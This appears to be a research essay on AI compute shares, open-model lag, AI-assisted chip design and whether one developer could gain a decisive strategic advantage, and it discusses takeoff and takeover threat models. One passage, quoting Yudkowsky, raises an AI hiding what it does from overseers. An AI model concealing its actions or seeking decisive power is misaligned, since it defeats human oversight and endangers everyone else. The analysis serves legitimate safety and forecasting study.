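These estimates are nearly a year old, and spending has risen quickly since. The same five owners spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

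The compute gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may have widened or narrowed. In April OpenAI told investors that it expected to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic to have only 7 to 8, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts and Anthropic 7.5, the ratio of their electrical capacity would rise from 1.4 to 1.6. But OpenAI wrote this to impress investors, before Anthropic disclosed the full size of its own commitments. If Anthropic's compute instead grows a third faster each year than OpenAI's, as Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest, Anthropic will close the gap in about 16 months. The outcome will depend on budgets and contracts, because better chips are available to both companies.

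The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity for running AI agents but only half of its peak arithmetic, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data. A developer with mostly Blackwell chips can therefore run more agents than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. The 73 percent figure comes from a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked that calculation on one large model, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the expected output.

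### Seventeen leading models in 28 months

Developers also differ in how well they use their compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, although Anthropic was using about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored only 155.1, even though Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic. Evidently, a compute lead of less than two to one doesn't determine who has the best model.

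Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each top model kept the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, takes the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition.

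This is partly right, but the 17 changes were changes of model, and the same company sometimes made both the old leader and the new one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI held the top position for 194 days in a row.

The index also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. The highest score rose by about 11 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so some of the changes of leader may not have been real. The record is still good evidence that, after early 2024, no company was far ahead in released models for long.

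### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. Several of the best come from Chinese developers with much less compute than the American leaders, so their lag is a useful measure of how quickly capabilities reach poorer competitors. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that open models had been four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones since January.

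For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model had needed a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The earlier average on Epoch AI's measure, from January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been catching up overall.

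Open models have been catching up with the frontier on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

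The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

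Neither test shows how long open models will take to match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict when open models will make the same jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was still significantly below the most recent leaders. A steady lag of a few months gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before everyone can exploit them, but it also gives the leader a few months in which nobody else has the capability, and this is when a threshold would matter.

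Better chips explain only part of how followers catch up. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Better training methods probably account for much of the difference in compute. Second Thoughts argues that Chinese developers also generate training data with American models and concentrate on areas where those models have already succeeded. If so, how fast followers catch up depends partly on what the leader releases.

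### What a leader can keep private

These lags are measured between released models, but a developer can use a new model long before its rivals can. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI also cannot rank a model with too few public benchmark results.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because it considered the model a serious cybersecurity risk. Second Thoughts pointed out that, apart from cybersecurity work, only Anthropic's engineers could use it, while some of Google's engineers were reportedly threatening to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's weaker public models. OpenAI suggested to investors that Anthropic had also lacked the compute to serve Mythos to everyone. OpenAI is a competitor,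 but its explanation is plausible, since a developer short of compute may not have enough to run a large new model for both its own staff and millions of customers.

The effect on the lag is easy to calculate. Let each developer's delay be the time between its first internal use of a model and the model's release. Then

private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a comparable model four months after the leader. If the leader waited five months to release its model and the follower waited one, the private lag is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months. If both waited equally long, the private lag is the same as the public one. Followers that publish open models to attract users probably release them quickly, so their private lag could be much longer than their public lag. The two lags may be nearly equal between OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders have no complete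 record of when either company first used its models.

Public benchmarks are also inaccurate because developers can train their models to do well on tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside companies that host the open models badly. Even so, doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate gives about the eight-month gap that Second Thoughts considers realistic for Chinese models.

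A leader can also shift compute from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. If it stopped serving customers, it could double its research compute almost immediately, which would put it six months ahead if compute grows fourfold a year. But it would lose most of its revenue, so it could not do this for long, and rivals could do the same if they noticed.

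## What changes when AI helps design and make chips

Premise 5 is that shared hardware will keep rivals level even during very rapid progress. Such progress would probably come from AI systems that do the work of researchers and engineers, so the premise depends on whether those systems mostly improve chips, which many developers can buy, or software, which one developer can keep to itself. It also depends on how long the improvements take to reach a data centre.

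### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and model designs, which produce better AI that can repeat the work. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps design better chips, and developers use those chips to train and run better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI systems and robots.

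| Loop | Who must cooperate | One cycle at today's speeds | Who gets the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | One developer and the owner of the chips it already uses | Days for faster code, months for a new model | The developer, until rivals copy or rediscover the method |
| Chip technology | Chip designers, foundries, memory makers and packaging firms | One to three years | The chip's buyers, or its designer alone if it keeps the chip |
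| Chip production | All of these, plus equipment makers, builders, power companies and governments | Several years | The chips' buyers and the countries that host the factories |

Davidson and colleagues call an intelligence explosion "software" if only the first loop drives progress, and "full-stack" if all three do. They expect power to spread more widely when an explosion needs more loops.

The speed of progress depends on the size of each improvement as well as the length of the cycle. A developer that finds a 1 percent improvement in its software every week is 1.7 times as efficient after a year (1.01^52). A chip generation that takes a year and doubles performance is a larger gain, though the developer gets none of it until the year ends.

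### From a specification to a working chip

Architects first specify what a chip should do. Engineers then describe its circuits in code, at the register-transfer level (RTL), and check that the code meets the specification. Electronic design automation (EDA) software, mostly from Synopsys and Cadence, turns the code into circuits and helps engineers arrange them on the silicon. The designer then sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes the first samples, and the designer tests them and corrects any faults before large-scale production begins.

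Speeding up one of these steps may shorten the whole process only slightly. Suppose a chip takes 30 months to go from specification to large-scale use, and arranging the circuits takes two of those months. If AI does that step in an afternoon, the chip still takes 28 months.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known AI system for chip design, works on that step. It decides where a chip's large blocks, such as its memory arrays, should go. It places them on a grid one at a time and then receives a score based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout is. Over many attempts it learns which placements score well. Before it works on a new TPU, it practises on blocks from earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that AlphaChip takes hours to produce layouts that match or beat those engineers produce in weeks or months.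 By 2024 Google had used it on three generations of TPU, and MediaTek, a large chip designer, had adapted it for its own products.

Several chip-design researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older methods. The main alternative is simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes to a layout and keeps most of those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one. In 2023, one academic group found that this decades-old technique did better than Google's method. AlphaChip's creators replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, had stopped training too early and had chosen outdated test chips. The dispute resumed in 2024, when Google named the method AlphaChip and called its layouts "superhuman", according to *Updates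 Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then repeated the test with most of these objections in mind, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They started from the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024, raised the number of processes collecting experience from 26 to 256, doubled the recommended training and added test designs for a more modern manufacturing process. They ran the layouts through a commercial design tool to measure power, speed and area. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better and needed much less computing.

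This is strong evidence about the version of AlphaChip that outsiders can use, but weaker evidence about how well AlphaChip works on TPUs. Google has not released all of its code and data, and AlphaChip may work best on the kind of chip it was trained on. Google has published figures showing that AlphaChip's layouts have shorter wires than its own engineers' layouts, but these don't show how much faster the finished TPUs run or how much sooner they reached a data centre.

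### Better circuits at Google, OpenAI and AMD

Newer systems rewrite the circuits themselves. In May 2025 Google announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best ones. It removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct answers and put the change into an upcoming TPU. According to Google's technical report, however, ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later step, so the TPU might have turned out much the same without AlphaEvolve.

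OpenAI has published more substantial results for Jalapeño, the inference chip it developed with Broadcom. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had shrunk the circuits of the chip's matrix unit by about 10 percent and those of its vector unit by about 13 percent. The matrix unit does most of the arithmetic, and the vector unit handles the remaining calculations. One redesigned multiplier was 15 percent smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. (In August OpenAI had presented a smaller saving for the vector unit, 8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.)

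The effect on the whole chip must be smaller than these percentages. If the two units covered half the chip and shrank by 11 percent on average, the chip would shrink by 5.5 percent. OpenAI could use the freed space for more arithmetic units, but they would not help much when the chip was waiting for data from memory.

OpenAI has also improved other companies' chips. Its model found improvements of up to 14 percent in the power, performance and area of AMD's flagship GPU designs, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI equates this with roughly a year of progress in less than five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. However, OpenAI sells the model, and 14 percent is the best case. AMD has provided better evidence by including some of the changes in a design it has already sent to be manufactured, where a mistake would be expensive.

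These gains will not stay with OpenAI. AMD also supplies Meta and Anthropic, so OpenAI's model is helping to improve chips that its competitors may use. OpenAI is also training a model with Synopsys to operate Synopsys's design tools as an expert would. If Synopsys offers the model to its customers, rival chip designers will get it too. But OpenAI can sell its skill at chip design and still keep its own chip private. It has no plans to offer Jalapeño to other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), which adds that Anthropic is looking into designing its own chips.

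OpenAI has also tested its models on whole processors, though only very small ones. In one task, a model received the code for a simple open-source processor and had to make it run more instructions per second. In the other, it had to design a processor from written requirements. A design scored zero if it gave wrong answers in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both processors when asked to improve them.

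All five models scored higher when they started from requirements than when they improved existing code. OpenAI points out that a model starting from requirements could leave out features that didn't raise its score, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that AI is better at inventing processors than at refining them. Also, no commercial designer would accept a chip 16 times as large. The tests show that newer models are better at this work than older ones, but not that they could design an accelerator without human engineers.

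### Start-ups that want to automate the whole design

Architect Labs has come closest to having AI design an entire accelerator. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and the company says its AI then produced and checked the circuits and wrote the basic software in under two weeks. No foundry has made the chip. The design runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other designs. The company claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, but Tom's Hardware notes that this is a projection for a manufactured version.

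Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to extend that work. Engineers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each one separately, while Ricursive's system is supposed to optimise the whole chip at once. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie argues that companies could afford specialised chips for many more purposes if a design took a week instead of a year or two. Investors valued Ricursive at $4 billion in January 2026, although it had no commercial chip or public benchmarks at the time, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*.

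Ricursive Intelligence (2026) calls slow and expensive chip design the primary bottleneck to AI progress. That claim is hard to reconcile with the shortages of memory and packaging, which faster design would not end. Goldie's partial answer is that a more efficient chip gets more computing out of each scarce wafer.

Cheap design would also weaken one reason to sell chips widely. In the earlier example, a designer that spent $2 billion on a chip and earned $22,500 on each one had to sell about 89,000 to break even. If AI cut the design cost to $100 million, about 4,400 would be enough. Many more developers could then justify designing a private chip. They would all still depend on TSMC's factories and the same few memory makers, so cheap design would probably produce more private chips but not many more chips in total.

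Established designers may benefit as much as newcomers. Nvidia trains specialised models on its own circuits and documents, and no start-up or EDA company can see that material. It has also invested in Ricursive.

### How long Jalapeño really took

When OpenAI announced its Jalapeño chip in June, it claimed to have gone "from design to production in nine months" with help from its models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) described the nine months more narrowly, as the time from initial design to tape-out. Production at scale had still not begun by then.

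Even the narrower claim leaves out the early work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the nine months began with the first RTL code, and that OpenAI had a concept for the architecture by late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the hiring of the team in mid-2024. Peddie's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* dates the tape-out to November 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026.

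| Stage | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 |
| First RTL code to tape-out | early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 |
| Manufacture, testing and preparation | November 2025 to end of 2026 | 13 |
| Total | | 29 |

The nine-month stage was less than a third of the project. If AI had done that stage instantly, the project would still have taken 20 months.

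It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. Designing a specialised chip from scratch normally takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. Jalapeño took half that time or less counting from the first RTL code, but only slightly less than usual counting from the first hires. Broadcom also reuses circuits from its earlier chips, which saves time without any AI. Shan and colleagues accept that AI made a real difference, but they credit OpenAI's spending, its practical design choices and a very good team as well.

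The last stage has been the slowest. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* warned that testing, manufacturing yield, system integration and software still stood between tape-out and large-scale use. In August, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had only engineering samples. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was still in talks on 1 December to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia's systems are about 40 times that capacity.

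These delays reduce the advantage of a good design. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues confirmed some of the results in OpenAI's laboratory but consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, since Rubin and Jalapeño both use the latest memory. Their earlier analysis of Nvidia's claims put Rubin at 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. The two multiples come from different tests, so they do not prove that Rubin is better than Jalapeño. But Rubin was starting to reach customers in August, and OpenAI's rivals can buy it.

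### Faster design with the same factories

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and ramp up, so one cycle takes 30 months. If AI becomes much better at chip design than it was in 2025 and cuts design to 2 months, design becomes nine times as fast. The full cycle still takes 14 months, so it runs only about 2.1 times as fast (30 / 14).

| | Design | Manufacture and ramp-up | Whole cycle | Speed |
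|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 months | 12 months | 30 months | 1.0 |
| Fast design | 2 months | 12 months | 14 months | 2.1 |
| Instant design | none | 12 months | 12 months | 2.5 |
| Fast design and fast manufacture | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 3.8 |

Perfect design tools could not push the speed beyond 2.5 unless the factories also got faster. Some of the 12 months would be hard to remove. An advanced wafer usually spends about three months in a factory, where machines add one layer after another. If the samples have a serious fault, the foundry must make new masks and put more wafers through the same steps. AI could save months by finding faults before tape-out, but the factory would still have to add the layers in order.

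Companies can also release new chips more often than once per cycle by working on several generations at once. OpenAI's second-generation chip was well into development before the first had entered service. This helps customers who want a better chip every year, but it does less for a feedback loop in which AI running on each chip helps design the next. Until the first chip exists, any AI that helps design the second must run on older hardware.

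Building a factory takes even longer. TSMC began constructing its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Suppose a new chip needs a new factory that takes 42 months to build, and engineers design the chip during construction. With another 12 months for manufacture and ramp-up, the first large deliveries come after 54 months. Cutting the design time from 18 months to 2 would not make those deliveries any earlier, because manufacture can't start until the factory is built.

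AI could shorten this only by speeding up construction and the supply of machines. If robots halved the 42 months, the total would still be 33 months. The new factories would also need scanners from ASML and equipment from many other firms, and each supplier would have to expand its own factories. The chip-production loop would start slowly, but it could eventually make an enormous difference because it is the only one that adds factories.

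### What arrives during a lead of a few months

Suppose one developer builds an AI system that can design a chip three times as good as any other, and its closest rival builds an equally capable system four months later. With a 14-month cycle, the leader's skill at chip design adds nothing to its compute until its first chips arrive in month 14. The rival's first chips arrive in month 18.

After that, the advantage grows gradually. Suppose each developer has 100 units of compute in month 14 and receives enough chips to add 100 units a year if the chips are ordinary. From month 14 to month 18, each receives a third of a year's chips. The leader's chips are three times as good, so it reaches 200 units while the rival reaches 133. A year and a half after its breakthrough, the leader therefore has 1.5 times as much compute as its rival, and from then on the rival gets the better chips too. A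 software method that doubled efficiency could have given the leader a larger advantage within weeks.

If the most rapid progress lasts only six months, any chips that either developer's AI designs in that period will arrive after it ends. Until then, the two developers compete with the chips they have installed, deliveries of existing designs they have already ordered, and whatever software they can invent. This partly supports the original argument, because the leader cannot pull ahead with a secret chip. But it also removes the protection that shared hardware was supposed to give the followers. Even if they have equal access to every future improvement, those improvements will come too late to offset the leader's software.

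Over several years, better chips do arrive, and waiting for them then puts a buyer further behind than it used to. Price-performance has recently doubled about every 20 months. If each generation brought the same improvement but the cycle ran 2.1 times as fast, price-performance would double in less than 10 months. At the present rate, an eight-month wait, like the one Oracle's customers face for Google's newest TPUs, means a dollar buys about 24 percent less compute. At the faster rate, it buys about 44 percent less. Premise 3 would therefore require suppliers to treat rivals more equally than they do now, at a time when a few months' head start was more valuable.

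### Can software improve quickly on the same chips?

If new chips arrive too late, a lead of a few months depends largely on how fast software can improve without them. Forethought, the research organisation behind *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, argues that software could improve very fast. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems can do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. A developer could soon run far more of these automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software would then let the same chips run even more of them, or cleverer ones.

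Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers, and

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 4.2 and 3.0 months. If *r* is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

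Forethought concludes that *r* is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. One analysis it cites found that the efficiency of training language models doubled every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the number of tokens a dollar buys, at constant quality, doubled every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about 6 months. Among algorithms of all kinds, by contrast, nearly half had hardly improved in decades.

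The main objection is that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. During the years Forethought measured, developers' compute grew rapidly along with their staff. If the extra compute produced much of the progress, a million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists express this disagreement with a formula for the pace of research:

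pace = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is the compute for experiments, both relative to today. The more negative the exponent *ρ*, the harder it is to replace one with the other. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays at 1. The equal weights are only illustrative.

| *ρ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
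|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.25 | 8 times | 16 times |
| close to 0 | 32 times | none |

Nobody has measured *ρ* well enough to choose between these rows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025, using 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour could replace compute fairly easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for useful experiments getting larger as the best models do.

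Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Training a new model would take less time for the same reason. But researchers can run more experiments this way only if they can shrink them, which isn't possible when an idea has to be tested near the scale of the largest model. If each test needs a tenth of the compute that the developer can use in three months, the developer can run ten tests in that time, however efficient its software has become.

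Some important ideas seem to be of this second kind. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated the sources of past gains in training efficiency, including the gains behind Forethought's 8-month figure. Most of the improvement they could explain came from replacing an older kind of language model with the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute. Developers stuck with the chips of 2012 would have gained much less from the switch. This is a serious problem for projecting past software progress onto fixed hardware.

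Tom Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023, gives a slower forecast. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The model combines better software, better chips and growing budgets, so it does not isolate the effect of software. It is also not independent of the Forethought report, which Davidson co-wrote. Three years is long enough for one 30-month chip cycle or two 14-month ones, so followers could still benefit from better chips. They could not in an explosion that lasts a few months.

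In 2026, AI found ways to get more performance from existing chips. According to OpenAI, AI-written code ran selected parts of one model on the Jalapeño chip 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. If those parts had taken up half the original running time, the whole model would have run about 25 percent faster with no new hardware. Gains of this size may not continue, because software for a brand-new chip usually has easy improvements left in it.

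If DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with a seventh of the training compute, the compute needed for the same result halved every three months, twice as fast as Forethought's estimate. But the compute comparison is speculative, and DeepSeek may have learned from American models. A better test would be a leading developer whose research compute stayed flat for a year while AI took over most of its research. OpenAI's record can't provide that test, because the electrical capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025.

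## Whether one project could pull far ahead

A developer can be far ahead in a weak sense or a very strong one. In the weakest sense, it has a better product, and customers prefer its model for some weeks or months until a rival releases one as good. Developers have been overtaking one another in this way since early 2024.

A lead that grows by itself is more serious. The leader's AI helps the leader improve faster than its rivals, so the ratio between them rises even if they all spend the same amount on chips. The strongest kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder take over the world.

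Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because many different organisations might control them.

Nobody knows how large a technological lead would be decisive. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War as a guide. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. The war is good evidence about conventional battles but weaker evidence about world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country that has them could still threaten a far more advanced enemy.

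### A four-month gap in an accelerating takeoff

Bostrom argues that whether one project could pull far ahead depends mainly on how long the AI takeoff lasts. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. He lists six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, and the gaps ranged from one month to five years. Projects separated by such gaps would go through a takeoff lasting decades at the same time, but if the takeoff lasted a few weeks, the first project would probably finish before the next one began.

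He expresses the pace of progress as

speed of improvement = effort / difficulty

The effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself, the people in its project and the rest of the world, in which Bostrom includes the semiconductor industry. At first, people do nearly all the work. At a point he calls the crossover, the AI begins to contribute more than everyone else combined.

In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and further improvement gets easier as capability rises. The first doubling after the crossover takes only 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable. The table applies the same equation to two identical projects that reach the crossover four months apart, with capability at the crossover set to 1.

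| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 25 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 17.9 | 259 | 5.8 | 44 |

The follower stays four months behind, yet the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 1.4 to 44. Bostrom does not offer this curve as a forecast, since it reaches infinity in month 18 and he says the assumptions would fail before then, as the AI approached physical limits. But in any takeoff that speeds up, a constant gap in time produces a growing gap in capability.

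In this model, better chips from outside help both projects equally but don't stop the gap between them from growing, because each AI soon contributes much more to its own improvement than the chip industry does. This result assumes that an AI can improve itself that quickly with the chips it has, which is doubtful if research needs many large experiments.

### Why Hanson and Christiano expect rivals to keep up

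Hanson replied in 2014 that a small project could not overtake the world unless it improved AI faster than everyone else put together. Innovators usually sell access to their improvements, so others can build on them. If better software makes it easier to write software, programmers outside the project benefit too, so the project gains little advantage over them unless the effect is much stronger inside the project.

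Hanson also thinks that intelligence consists of a great many separate skills, so no single discovery could improve them all. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. In *Foom Update*, a later blog post, he accepted that architecture had substantially influenced the newest systems. But he observed that the best of them were not much better than the second and third best, which is still true of released models.

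Hanson's premise that the project is small has held up less well. OpenAI used about 11 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers used 38 percent. A project of OpenAI's size still can't outdo everyone else by effort alone, but it needs a much smaller advantage to pull far ahead than the project Hanson imagined.

Christiano estimated in his guest passage for Grace's post that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then match $10 trillion of ordinary spending, about an eighth of world output at the time. He added in the comments that a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Budgets have since grown, and a project that spends $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

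Christiano also expects AI to improve continuously. He thinks that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that has already transformed the economy. In a passage he and Yudkowsky discuss, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19 percent a year before reaching 100 percent. By then many firms would be investing heavily in AI, and no project could catch the world unprepared.

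Christiano allows for one exception. If AI research suddenly became much more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might already hold 90 percent of the resources that mattered. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because people would see the change coming and bid up the price of those resources.

### Yudkowsky's case that small differences can be decisive

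Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a better one, but he denies that its impact must be only slightly smaller. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design, yet they have not got 10 percent of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo used only a little new technology but broke the trend in Go performance. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost good enough to do so, but it was of little use as a source of power.

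His examples about AI itself depend on thresholds. An AI has a good reason to behave if it can hide 95 percent of what it is doing, but not if it can hide everything. A project with nearly the same technology as the leader might therefore be unable to do the one thing that matters.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, and whatever engineers deliberately work on tends to improve steadily. Yudkowsky regards this as an argument from ignorance, because it explains why AI might differ from evolution without showing that it will.

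In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, who mostly agreed with Christiano on this point, cited a large search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in past technological trends. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, and the country with the most money to spend developed them. But the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Software for games and standard tests had improved fairly steadily, without making ten years of progress in one.

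This record makes a sudden leap by a small, poor project look unlikely. It is weaker evidence about what happens after AI can do research by itself. Shulman expects broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, after weaker AI has already produced a great deal of economic value. So even if Christiano is right about the years before the explosion, a four-month gap could still be dangerous during it.

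Shulman also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if one team's discovery, rather than more spending, caused a large jump in automated programming or in solving problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The jump would have to be much bigger than those from past discoveries such as the transformer.

### Kokotajlo's model of private innovation

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull far ahead even if Christiano was right that progress would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast. At several points in the last 300 years, Kokotajlo argued, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take between four months and three years. He thought there was at least a 30 percent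 chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

In his model, every project makes innovations and decides whether to publish each one or keep it private. A project can use all the public innovations and its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations can therefore use the most in total, even if the others together invent far more.

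Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and its rival makes 10. If both keep all their innovations secret, the gap between them grows by 2 a year. If 80 percent of each developer's innovations become public through sales, the leader keeps 2.4 a year secret and the rival keeps 2, so the gap grows by 0.4 a year. The last column shows how much further behind the rival falls each year, measured by the time it would need to reach the leader's current total.

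| | Leader gains each year | Rival gains each year | Growth in the gap | Growth in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep everything | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 weeks |
| Both release 80% | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 1 week |
| Leader keeps everything, rival releases 80% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 year |

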